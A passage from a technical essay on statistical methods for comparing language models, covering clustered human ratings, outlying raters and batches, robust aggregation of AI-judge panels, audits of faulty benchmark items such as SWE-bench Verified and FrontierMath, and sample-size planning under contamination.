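- The first draws a set of items and a set of raters, and uses the same raters for every item. This preserves each rater's habits across items.
- The second draws new raters for each item, so it ignores those habits.
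- The third draws whole batches of items, then draws items and raters within each batch.

Each simulation drew one set of human ratings as the reference and another as model A's responses. Model B's responses came from the same process, but with a fixed share randomly altered. A was therefore better by design, and a good test should detect this. The altered share is called ε, but it measures simulated noise in B's responses and is unrelated to a contamination share.

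They applied the first two schemes to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of all 350 conversations. They measured accuracy as the share of items on which a model's most common response matched the most common human response. With 30% of B's responses altered and 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation tracked raters across items and 0.019 when it did not. They applied the second and third schemes to the Stanford toxicity dataset, in which raters judged social media comments in batches of 20. The table gives the smallest tested number of ratings at which the difference in accuracy was significant at the 0.05 level.

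| Dataset | Share of B's responses altered | Ratings needed, ignoring rater habits | Ratings needed, tracking raters or batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DICES | 30% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES | 20% | 25,000 | over 50,000 |
| Toxicity | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity | 20% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The fivefold increases for the toxicity data are approximate, because Pandita and colleagues tested only certain total numbers of ratings, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. A reported rise from 500 to 2,500 could reflect a true increase of anywhere from about twofold to tenfold. For each total, they also report the lowest p-value among several ways of dividing the ratings between items and raters, so an evaluator who has to choose the division in advance may need more ratings.

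### Dependent prompts and rewordings

Prompts can form batches that nobody has labelled. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) converted prompts into vectors that represent their meaning and measured how strongly the vectors clustered. Randomly scattered points score about 0.5 on this measure. All 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks scored above 0.6, and the world history questions in MMLU scored 0.90. Similar prompts don't necessarily produce correlated results, so the researchers also tested whether grouping similar prompts improved predictions of model performance.

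Their model gives all prompts in a group the same success rate, learns the number of groups from the data and averages the groups with equal weight. On four sets of adversarial prompts, the model reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%. If each group counts as a single prompt, they estimate that ordinary methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. In one test, attacks on two models succeeded 31% and 21% of the time by the ordinary calculation, but 26% and 24% after the correction.

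That correction also changes the target distribution. With equal weights, 50 near-copies of one attack together count as much as a single unusual attack, which is appropriate only if the evaluation is meant to cover kinds of attack regardless of how often each is used. The model's intervals can also be narrower than the ordinary ones, because they include uncertainty about the groups in the benchmark but not about which groups a new benchmark would contain.

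Shared wording can invalidate tests that assume independent responses. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) studied simulated surveys in which a language model plays many different shoppers. Each shopper sees several wordings of two messages and says whether they would buy the product. To measure false positives, they compared two sets of wordings that both described sneakers, so there was no real difference to find. Standard practice is to calculate each shopper's preference and apply the sign test or the Wilcoxon test, as if the shoppers were independent. But if one set of wordings is slightly more appealing by chance, it sways many shoppers in the same direction.

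They repeated the experiment with ten language models, one of which always answered yes. For the other nine, with 10 wordings per message and five repeats of each question, the sign test at a 0.05 level gave these false positive rates:

| Simulated shoppers | Sign test | Permutation by wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0% to 32% | 1% to 8% |
| 50 | 31% to 71% | 2% to 8% |

The permutation test averages over all shoppers for each wording and randomly reverses the sign of each wording's result, so it treats the wordings as the batches. Clustering by shopper would not have fixed the sign test, which already counts each shopper once. Adding shoppers raised the sign test's false positive rate because it reduced other noise but not the shared effect of the wordings. Helm and Priebe recommend spending a limited budget on more wordings before adding shoppers or repeats.

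## When whole raters or batches are outliers

Rating data can have both outliers and dependence. A bot, a careless worker or a rater with a grudge may spoil every rating in a batch, which makes the whole batch an outlier. *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (Ng, Berrett and Yu, 2026) defines batch contamination as Huber's mixture applied to batches. With probability 1 − ε, a batch consists of independent draws from P, and with probability ε its contents are arbitrary. The values in an outlying batch may depend on one another in any way, and two outlying batches need not resemble each other.

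### Outlying raters in the 250-rater example

In the earlier example, 250 raters each compared A's and B's answers to 20 prompts, and A won 53% of the 5,000 ratings. Clustering by rater gave a standard error of 1.2 points and a p-value of 0.006. Now suppose that each rater has a probability ε of being an outlier who always picks A. If the models are equally good, these raters raise A's expected win rate to (1 + ε)/2, so the test statistic becomes

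z = (0.53 − 0.5 − ε/2)/0.012.

The table compares the resulting p-values with those from a naive analysis, which allows for the outliers but treats all 5,000 ratings as independent.

| Share of outlying raters | Bias (points) | Naive p-value | Clustered p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
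| 5% | 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The critical share is 2.0%, or about five raters. The naive analysis would put it at 3.7%.

Outlying raters who all vote the same way also add variance. A 2% share means five such raters on average, but the number varies by about 2.2 from sample to sample. Each one gives A 10 more wins than an honest rater would, so this variation moves A's total by about 22 wins, or 0.44 points. If the outliers were single ratings scattered among the raters, the same share would move the total by only about 5 wins. The extra variance from outlying raters raises the standard error from 1.20 to 1.27 points and the p-value from 0.048 to 0.058.

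A clustered standard error calculated from the data already includes the variance from outlier raters, because it uses every rater's total. An analyst who instead calculates a design effect using ρ from a cleaner study has to add that variance separately. Five raters who always pick A would raise the estimated ρ only from 0.10 to about 0.12, which an analyst could mistake for slightly stronger tastes among the raters.

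The mixture model assumes that raters become outliers regardless of their preferences. Someone with access to the ratings could rewrite the votes of the raters who most disliked A, gaining A up to 20 wins per rater instead of 10. The bias is then at most ε rather than ε/2. The p-value for a 2% share rises to as much as 0.20, and the critical share falls to 1.0%.

When batches are uneven, the share of outlying raters can differ greatly from the share of outlying ratings. Suppose, as before, that 50 raters supply 60 ratings each and the other 200 supply 10 each. If five of the prolific raters always pick A, they contribute 6% of the ratings and bias the result by 3 points, which is A's whole lead. Five of the other raters contribute only 1%. People who rush may well complete more tasks, so the analyst should state ε as a share of ratings when batches are uneven.

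### Dependence as a form of contamination

An analyst might hope to avoid clustering by choosing an ε large enough to cover the dependence too. This works under one condition. Put the ratings in order, and suppose that A's probability of winning the next one is never above 1/2 + ε, whatever has happened so far. The coupling argument used earlier for independent prompts then still applies, because each rating can have its own independent random number, and A wins only when that number is below 1/2 + ε. Therefore

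P(A wins x or more) ≤ P(Bin(n, 1/2 + ε) ≥ x).

This is the worst-case p-value for total variation contamination, and it holds for any kind of dependence that respects the cap.

*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* extends the idea beyond wins and losses. In its adaptive contamination model, an adversary sees all earlier observations and then chooses the distribution of the next one. That distribution must lie within ε of one that the null hypothesis allows. The robust e-value described earlier stays valid under this model.

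The adaptive model applies to a manipulator who adds votes whenever A falls behind, or to a mild influence of one rating on the next. Suppose that each choice repeats the previous one 51% of the time. A's probability of winning is then always 51% or 49%, so ε = 1% covers this case, and the worst-case p-value for 2,650 wins in 5,000 is 0.002. This is very cautious, because the repetition favours B as often as A. The true p-value is about 0.00002.

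For differences in raters' tastes, the method fails completely. A standard way to describe such differences is the beta-binomial model, in which each rater has a personal win rate for A, drawn from a beta distribution. If the models are equally good and ρ = 0.1, then after a rater has given A w wins in t ratings, the probability that A wins that rater's next rating is

(4.5 + w)/(9 + t).

The probability of another win is 0.55 after one win, about 0.76 after ten straight wins, and about 0.84 after nineteen. The cap has to cover every possible history, so ε must be 34%. Covering a single win alone requires 5%, which already exceeds A's 3-point lead and gives a p-value above 0.99.

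The cap is so conservative because it treats every rater as someone who might strongly favor A, when for each such rater there is probably another who prefers B. The analyst can avoid this by applying the adaptive model to raters instead of ratings. The assumption is then that, whatever earlier raters did, the next rater's whole batch comes from a distribution within ε of an honest one. Clustering by rater accounts for differences in taste, so ε has to cover only the outliers.

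### What a batch reveals about its source

When each rater scores a batch, we can recognise some outliers from the scores, which is impossible with one rating per rater. A single win for A is no evidence of whether the rater was honest, but 20 wins out of 20 are considerable evidence, since a rater with no preference would produce them about once in a million batches.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, worked out how much this helps. Their motivating example is a phone keyboard that learns typing errors from millions of people, a few of whom may be trying to sabotage it. Each source supplies at least k samples. A share of at least 1 − ε of the sources are honest, and each honest source draws from a distribution within η of the target. The others may submit anything, even after seeing the honest data. Qiao and Valiant proved that the smallest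 achievable error is of order

η + ε/√k,

however many sources there are. With single samples it is of order η + ε, so batches of 100 could cut the part due to outliers by a factor of roughly ten.

Win rates illustrate the explanation in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019). If honest raters all have the same underlying win rate, their observed rates vary around it by about 0.5/√k, or 11 points for 20 ratings. The analyst can spot and remove outlying raters whose rates fall far outside that range. Outlying raters whose rates fall within it can move the overall average only by their share multiplied by the width of the range. If their share is ε = 2%, that is about 0.2 points, compared with 1 point for raters who always pick A.

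No method can do much better, because outliers can make two different win rates produce the same data. Qiao and Valiant constructed such a pair, and Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, express the resulting limit in terms that apply directly to win rates: the error can't be guaranteed to fall below

η + ε/(2√(2k)).

For ε = 2%, k = 20 and η = 0, this limit is 0.16 points. A direct calculation for win rates near one half gives a somewhat higher limit. A 2% share of outliers can make win rates of 49% and 51% indistinguishable when each rater gives one rating, but only rates as close as 49.7% and 50.3% when each rater gives 20.

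Ng and colleagues obtain the same ε/√k error for the average of normally distributed scores. The error is larger for scores with frequent extreme values, such as costs. If the analyst can assume only that the variance is finite, the error is of order √(ε/k), which is about seven times as large for ε = 2%.

These results describe rates of improvement, but the constants also matter a great deal for ordinary evaluations. Qiao and Valiant's method counts how many sources gave each possible number of wins, then looks for a narrow range of win rates that could explain the counts from all but a small share of the sources. For ε below 1/900, it guarantees an error of at most 3η + 60ε/√k. When η = 0, the plain average has a bias of at most ε, so the guarantee is an improvement only if each source supplies more than 3,600 samples.

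Jain and Orlitsky's method tolerates up to 40% outlying batches and runs much faster. For win rates, it works roughly as follows:

1. Find the median of the batches' win rates.
2. Give each batch a score of zero if its win rate is within 3√(ln(6e/ε)/k) of that median, and otherwise the square of its distance from the median.
3. If the total score is too high, delete a batch at random, with probability proportional to its score, and repeat.

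They prove that each deleted batch has at least a 95% chance of being an outlier. In their simulations, the method did nearly as well as one that was told which batches were bad. But for ε = 2% and 20 ratings per rater, the cutoff in step 2 is 174 percentage points, so the method would never delete a rater. When the median is 50%, a rater who always picks A gets a nonzero score only with more than about 240 ratings. An analyst with smaller batches needs a tighter cutoff, which the proof doesn't cover.

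### Honest disagreement as cover

The theory assumes that honest sources differ only slightly. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) gives crowdsourcing as an application and allows honest users to have slightly different distributions, but raters often differ more than that. With ρ = 0.1, personal win rates have a standard deviation of 16 points, so η would have to exceed 30 points to cover nearly all honest raters, and an error bound that includes so large an η is useless.

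The bound is so large because it covers the case where every honest source errs in the same direction. If the raters are a random sample of the population and the target is the population's average preference, their differences mostly cancel out. Disagreement among honest raters still does harm, because it makes outliers harder to detect. The table shows the standard deviation of honest raters' observed win rates when the models are equally good.

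| Ratings per rater | All honest raters alike | Honest raters differ (ρ = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 points | 50 points |
| 5 | 22 points | 26 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 17 points |
| 500 | 2 points | 16 points |

Longer batches keep narrowing the range in which an outlier can pass as honest if honest raters are alike, but the range hardly narrows after 20 ratings if they differ. With ε = 2% and roughly normal tastes, the unavoidable error is about 0.5 points at 20 ratings per rater, and it never falls below about 0.4 points however many ratings each rater gives.

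For example, suppose five outlying raters each pick A 18 times out of 20, which does 80% as much damage as always picking A. If honest raters were alike, there would be only about a 5% chance that any of 250 would pick A that often, so the five outliers would stand out. With ρ = 0.1, about five honest raters would also pick A that often. An analyst who found ten such raters might suspect a problem but couldn't tell which five were honest, and a real advantage for A would also increase the number of raters who favor it this heavily.

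Deleting raters for unusual preferences can remove part of the population that the evaluation is meant to represent. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps every rater. For each human rater, its model estimates the probability of reporting "A", "B" or "tie" given each possible underlying verdict. On a set of rated summaries, the model found different patterns for experts and crowdworkers without using labels that identified the two groups.

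For AI judges, the model estimates how much the order of the answers affects their choices. Suppose a judge picks A 77% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. Averaging the two log-odds removes the order effect and gives a preference for A of about 60%. The analyst can measure and correct a bias like this, so it doesn't need to count towards ε. The method assumes, among other things, that a human rater's habits are the same for every item and that raters usually report the verdict correctly.

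### The average rater and the median rater

A simpler defence against outlying raters is to calculate each rater's win rate and take the median instead of the mean. A rater who always picks A then counts no more than one who slightly prefers A. If the outliers all favour A, they raise the median to the point with a share 1/(2(1 − ε)) of honest raters below it. For ε = 2% this is the 51.0th percentile of honest raters, where the win rate is about 0.5 points above the honest median. This bias is half that of the mean and about as small as any method can make it.

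The median is also less precise, with a standard error of about 1.5 points compared with 1.2 for the mean. The next table assumes that both estimates are 53% and that honest raters' win rates are roughly normally distributed.

| Share of outlying raters | Bias of mean | Bias of median | p-value from mean | p-value from median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
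| 2% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

At 2%, the median's larger standard error cancels out its smaller bias, so it brings no real gain. At 5% the median does better, though neither result is significant. If both estimates were 55%, the p-values for a 5% share would be 0.02 for the mean and 0.007 for the median. In this example, the median gives the smaller p-value when A's lead over 50% is less than about one and a half times ε. The number of raters doesn't affect that comparison, because it changes both standard errors by the same factor.

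With 20 ratings each, raters' win rates move in steps of 5 points, so the raw median is too coarse to use directly. An analyst can instead run an exact test on the number of raters who picked A more often than B. Suppose 141 of the 250 raters did, after a coin toss for each rater who split 10–10. The p-value is P(Bin(250, 1/2) ≥ 141) = 0.025 without outliers and P(Bin(250, 0.51) ≥ 141) = 0.05 with a 2% share of outlying raters. By the coupling argument, the second p-value remains valid even if outlying raters react to what earlier raters did.

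The median and the average can favour different models, as with skewed completion times. If 60% of raters pick A 45% of the time and the other 40% pick A 65% of the time, A wins 53% of all ratings, but most raters prefer B.

### Panels of AI judges

Some evaluations use several language models as judges and combine their scores for each answer, usually by averaging. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies Huber's mixture to such panels, giving each judge its own contamination rate. A judge's score is correct on average unless the judge fails, in which case the score can be anything. An outlier is one judge's scores for one item, so a judge can fail on some items and do well on the rest.

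Software has to extract the scores from the judge's text, and if it can't read them it may record a zero. Acharya and colleagues measured how often extraction failed for 13 judges with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters. The average failure rate was 0.6% on HelpSteer 2, a set of answers rated by people, and 3.4% on the multilingual HelpSteer 3. There were no failures on a third benchmark, UltraFeedback. The smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of the HelpSteer 3 items, but the published data list only 100 items for that benchmark, so this figure is uncertain by about 9 points either way.

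Suppose three judges score an answer that deserves a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. If two give it a 3 and the third's output is unreadable and recorded as 0, the average is 2 and the median is 3. Such zeros can distort a comparison if they are more common for one model, perhaps because its answers are longer. If 3.4% of model A's scores became zeros but only 0.6% of model B's did, A's average would fall by about 0.08 relative to B's.

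Judges often score several attributes, such as correctness and clarity. To combine these scores, Acharya and colleagues use the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' sets of scores. For a single attribute, it is the ordinary median. If two of three judges are within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median is within 1.16r, whatever scores the third judge gives. If two of the three fail, it can be far from the truth. If each judge failed independently on 3.4% of items, two or more would fail together on about 0.3% of items, but at a 30% failure rate they would do so on 22%.

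They tested the method by replacing judges' scores with artificial errors at rates of up to 50%. The benefit depended heavily on the kind of error:

- When they set each attribute at random to the lowest or highest score for 30% of the judgments, the typical error of one three-judge panel was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average.
- When they replaced scores with zeros, or with the mirror image of the correct scores, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 for one of the panels.
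- When they used extreme values far outside the scale, the average's error reached about 4,951 and the geometric median's was about 9.2.
- Without added errors, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% larger than the average's, with a typical difference of 0.9%.

The third result is less impressive than it looks because the scale runs only from 0 to 4. An error of 9.2 is also useless on that scale, and rejecting impossible scores would beat both methods. Acharya and colleagues also prove that the average can have unlimited bias at any contamination rate, but this proof too requires scores without limits. On this scale, a contamination rate of 3.4% can shift the average by at most 0.14.

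As a control, Acharya and colleagues replaced judges' scores with the correct scores plus moderate random noise. All the methods became more accurate as the share of replaced scores rose, presumably because the noisy scores were better than the judges' own. Averaging did slightly better than the geometric median. Robust aggregation therefore helps when scores are wrong in a consistent direction, while averaging is better when they are imprecise but right on average. They note that they haven't yet tested the method on a large scale against naturally occurring failures. The analyst can mark unreadable outputs as missing instead, provided that the failures are unrelated to the score the judge would have given.

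Judges tend to be wrong together, which is a more serious problem for both methods. Acharya and colleagues found average correlations between judges' scores of 0.49 on HelpSteer 2, 0.49 on HelpSteer 3 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. By the design-effect formula, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about 2.0, 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges. These figures are probably too low, because accurate judges also agree with one another when they are right. When the researchers instead measured whether judges came close to the reference scores on the same items, the correlations were 0.45 to 0.53.

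Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between judges' errors directly. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority of 100 human annotations per item. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth

9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

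independent votes. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or estimating their error patterns statistically, closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

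Medians and similar methods assume that bad scores are a minority on each item. In Kohli's data, all nine judges chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them. A robust method can't correct those 29 errors because no judge dissented. An evaluator who uses such a panel must count the items the panel mislabels towards ε for prompts, and needs human labels to estimate how many there are.

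## Measuring the share of outliers and sizing the evaluation

Because the scores alone can't put an upper limit on ε, someone has to examine the prompts and ratings. Reading all of them is best but often impractical. Reviewers can also set a limit from a random sample, provided they don't know which model won.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose software picks 200 of the 1,000 prompts at random. Reviewers read each prompt and both answers without seeing the models' names or which answer the rater chose. They also check the log for signs that the rater never opened the answers. They follow written rules for identifying outliers, include doubtful cases, and find four.

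Four outliers in 200 prompts is 2%, but a larger share could have produced the same count by chance. The exact one-sided 99% upper limit is 5.7%, the share at which an audit of 200 prompts would find four or fewer outliers only 1% of the time. For A's 560 wins, the worst-case p-value at a mixture share of 5.7% is 0.025. There is at most a 1% chance that the limit is too low, so the analyst adds 0.01 and reports 0.035.

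To see why this sum is a valid p-value, let ε₀ be the true share of outliers and U the upper limit from the audit. Suppose the null hypothesis is true. The reported value, p_U + 0.01, can be 0.05 or less in only two ways:

- The limit is too low (U < ε₀). This happens at most 1% of the time.
- The limit is high enough, but p_U is still 0.04 or less. Since the worst-case p-value rises with the share, the p-value at ε₀ must then also be 0.04 or less, which happens at most 4% of the time.

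The probabilities of the two mistakes add up to at most 5%, and the same argument works for any other significance level. Adding them doesn't require the audit and the win count to be independent, so the reviewers can audit prompts from the evaluation itself.

The analyst has to choose the confidence level before the audit. A 95% limit would be lower, at 4.5%, but adding 0.05 would bring the total to 0.06. A 99.9% limit would be 7.2%, for a total of 0.069. A larger audit helps more than any change of level. If the reviewers had found eight outliers in 400 prompts, the 99% limit would be 4.3% and the total 0.018. With 200 prompts, a fifth outlier would have raised the total to 0.051, so a single borderline case could decide whether the result is significant. This is a good reason to write the rules for classifying outliers before the audit begins.

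The 5.7% limit applies to the pool the prompts came from. For the number of outliers among these 1,000 prompts, the same audit gives a 99% limit of 53. Using that limit, the worst-case p-value with blind placement is 0.016, or 0.026 after adding 0.01.

The audit gives much less support if faults can depend on the outcome. Under total variation contamination, a 5.7% share gives a p-value of 0.44. To keep the total below 0.05 under that model, the audit would need a limit of about 3.2%. Reviewers should count the faults and record the cause of each, because the cause determines which model applies.

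Reviewers also miss some outliers. If they catch each one with probability d, the analyst should divide the upper limit by d. The analyst can estimate d by planting known faults among the audited prompts and counting how many the reviewers find. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on errors in policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July a model found 99% on papers with a single error.

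If reviewers miss one outlier in six, the limit rises from 5.7% to 6.8% and A's lead is no longer significant. At a detection rate of 99%, the correction is negligible. These rates may not carry over to prompts and ratings, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a team should measure d on faults that resemble its own. The estimate of d also has sampling error, which the analyst can account for by using a lower confidence limit for d and adding another small amount to the p-value.

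### Testing the raters

Evaluators can't tell from a prompt whether the rater who judged it was paying attention, but they can test this by mixing in check items, which are pairs of answers where one is plainly right and the other plainly wrong. The checks must be able to catch the shortcut the evaluators are worried about. If the right answer is always the longer one, a rater who skims and picks the longer answer will pass every time.

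In the example with 250 raters and 20 prompts each, suppose A's answers are always longer, so a rater who picks by length always picks A. The software draws check items from a bank in which the longer answer is right half the time, so such a rater passes each check with probability 1/2. If each rater saw one check, seven such raters would all pass with probability 1/128, which is less than 1%. When all 250 raters pass, the 99% upper limit on the number who pick by length is therefore six.

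| Checks per rater, all passed | Upper limit on outlying raters | Clustered worst-case p-value plus 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.025 |

Giving each rater two checks adds 500 ratings and is enough to keep A's lead significant. Failures weaken the evidence even if the analyst drops the raters who fail, because each failure suggests that other outlying raters passed both checks. If four raters failed at least one check, up to six other outlying raters could remain.

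Check items are poor protection against raters who paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. A good chatbot will recognise a plainly wrong answer, so these raters will pass. On ordinary pairs they report the chatbot's preferences instead of their own, and several raters who use the same chatbot will make the same mistakes. Evaluators need other evidence to find them, such as logs of copying and pasting. If evaluators have no such evidence, they should include in ε the largest share of such raters that they can't rule out.

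### Why deleting outliers afterwards is not valid

Deleting the outliers that reviewers find is fine if they judged the prompts without knowing the outcomes, because the deletions then don't tend to favour A or B beyond removing the fault. But deleting the four outliers found in the audit doesn't remove those among the 800 prompts that nobody read, so the analyst still needs an allowance for them.

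Deleting prompts after seeing the scores can increase the false positive rate. Suppose that A and B are equally good and every prompt is sound. If a reviewer who knows the results reads only the prompts that A lost and deletes 5% of them as "ambiguous", A will come out significantly better on the ordinary test about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

A mechanical rule that treats both models alike can also fail. Suppose the scores are time differences from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the analyst deletes every score more than two standard deviations from the sample average before running a t-test. In large samples, the false positive rate is about 9%. Deleting extreme scores makes the data look less variable than they are, and because the cut-offs move with the sample average, the deletion doesn't remove the error in that average. The trimmed-mean test described earlier also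 drops extreme scores, but its standard error accounts for this.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows how to handle deletions openly. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, and Epoch, a research group, excludes 16 that don't run reliably on its systems. Epoch gives the reasons, such as tests that need network access, and calculates that the exclusions could inflate a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if the model solved every other problem and would have failed all 16. Epoch expects the real effect to be far smaller, because models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run.

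### What audits of benchmarks have found

Measured shares of faulty items vary widely, partly because auditors chose the items in different ways. In each SWE-bench Verified task, for example, a model must fix a reported software fault, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three experts reviewed every task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%, which it described as relatively low.

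The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found far more faulty tasks in that benchmark, which Epoch now labels "Flawed". At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks and found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). OpenAI chose the 138 because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so they were not a random sample. The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, which is a lower limit on the share of faulty tasks because the audit did not inspect the other 362.

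Choosing tasks that a model fails also favours finding tests that reject correct solutions. Most of the faulty tasks had such tests, which either demanded unstated details, such as a particular function name, or checked for features that the task never mentioned. Tests that accept wrong solutions are more likely to turn up among the tasks that models pass. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied solutions that had passed the tests in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of the original software reviewed these solutions and would have rejected many of them.

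METR's sample was limited to 95 of the 500 tasks, because METR recruited maintainers from only three of the 12 software projects. METR checked that models pass these tasks at about the usual rate. The maintainers also judged whether a solution was fit to merge, which is a different standard from whether it works. A solution that works but isn't fit to merge is an outlier if the target is code that a project would accept, but not if the target is working code.

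OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, partly based on models' failed attempts. Of the flagged tasks, a team using AI agents judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers formed a first opinion from the task, tests and reference solution before seeing any model's attempt, which is a sensible form of partial blinding.

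OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This assumes that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound, or that missed faults and false flags roughly cancel. A small random audit of the unflagged tasks would have provided an upper limit. If engineers had inspected 100 of them and found no faults, the 99% upper confidence limit on the share of unflagged tasks that are broken would be 4.5%, or 20 tasks. Together with the 249 tasks known to be broken, that would be at most 37% of the benchmark.

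FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems written and vetted by experts, had an even higher share. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. The corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, out of about 350.

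| Benchmark | Items inspected | Faulty items as a share of the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 that one model often failed | at least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 that a filter flagged | 27% to 34%, plus any faults the filter missed |
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review of the set, then human review | 42% |

These shares don't transfer to another set of prompts, and certainly not to ordinary requests rated by people. But they show that expert review while a benchmark is being built is weak evidence that ε is small. A's 560 wins remain significant only if the mixture share is at most 6.7%.

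Faulty items don't necessarily favour one model, though. One leading model passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it passed at least a third of the broken ones. In a comparison like that of A and B, A's lead would still be significant with 30% outliers if A's chance of winning each outlier was at most 61%. With 16% outliers, the limit would be about 71%.

An analyst needs evidence to assume such an even split, and OpenAI's first audit gives a reason to doubt it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, or 6% of the benchmark. On one of them, the tests required an option that the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included details of the software's later release notes, which mention that option. Leakage and a faulty test together favoured any model that remembered the answer. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic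 Bugs*, an article about research on benchmark faults, also warns that such faults can promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

### How many prompts the evaluation needs

Ordinary sample size calculations assume that every prompt is sound. Allowing for outliers means planning for the worst case under both hypotheses. With a mixture share of ε, the win rate in the sample could be as high as (1 + ε)/2 if A is no better than B, and as low as (1 − ε)p₁ if A's true win rate on P is p₁. The usable gap is the difference,

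p₁ − 1/2 − ε(p₁ + 1/2).

For a one-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, the number of prompts is approximately

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25/gap² ≈ 1.55/gap².

If A's true win rate is 55%, the gap is 5 points without outliers, 3.95 points with ε = 1%, and 1.85 points with ε = 3%. Halving the gap quadruples the sample size needed to detect it.

| True win rate | No outliers | ε = 1% | ε = 2% | ε = 3% | ε = 4% | No sample is large enough from |
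| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 3,900 | 16,000 | impossible | impossible | impossible | 2.0% |
| 55% | 620 | 990 | 1,800 | 4,500 | 24,000 | 4.8% |
| 60% | 150 | 200 | 250 | 340 | 490 | 9.1% |

The last column follows from a general result. A share ε of outliers can make two distributions look the same if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). Chen and colleagues use such pairs to derive a lower limit on the error of any robust method. Win rates of 50% and 55% are 0.05 apart in total variation distance, and ε/(1 − ε) reaches 0.05 when ε = 4.8%.

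The team needs fewer prompts if it wants 80% power only when there happen to be no outliers. The test still has to allow for outliers that favour A, but outliers no longer dilute the true win rate, so the gap is p₁ − 1/2 − ε/2. With a true win rate of 55% and an allowance of 3%, about 1,260 prompts are enough instead of 4,500. With this smaller sample, the team may miss a real difference if the outliers happen to favour B.

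Total variation contamination requires more prompts, because it moves both win rates by the full ε and leaves a gap of only p₁ − 1/2 − 2ε. For a 55% win rate, the evaluation needs about 1,700 prompts at ε = 1% and 15,000 at ε = 2%, and no number is enough once ε reaches 2.5%. Dependence between ratings increases the required sample further, whichever contamination model applies. If outlying prompts are scattered among raters who each supply 20 ratings with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so an evaluation that would need 990 independent ratings needs about 2,900.

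### Spending on prompts or on checks

A team can use these numbers to decide whether to spend money on checking prompts or on collecting more. Suppose that A's true win rate is 55% and that 3% of prompts in the pool are outliers. The team could collect 4,500 prompts and leave the outliers in. Or it could check every prompt before anyone compares the answers and remove enough outliers to reduce their share to 1%, in which case it would need only 990 prompts. Checking is the cheaper option if it costs less than about 3.5 times as much per prompt as collecting and rating.

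Reducing the share of outliers further, from 1% to zero, has a smaller benefit. It would save another 370 prompts, so it is worthwhile only if the extra checking takes less work than about 0.6 ratings per prompt. This comparison doesn't apply when the share is 5%, because no number of unchecked prompts would be enough.

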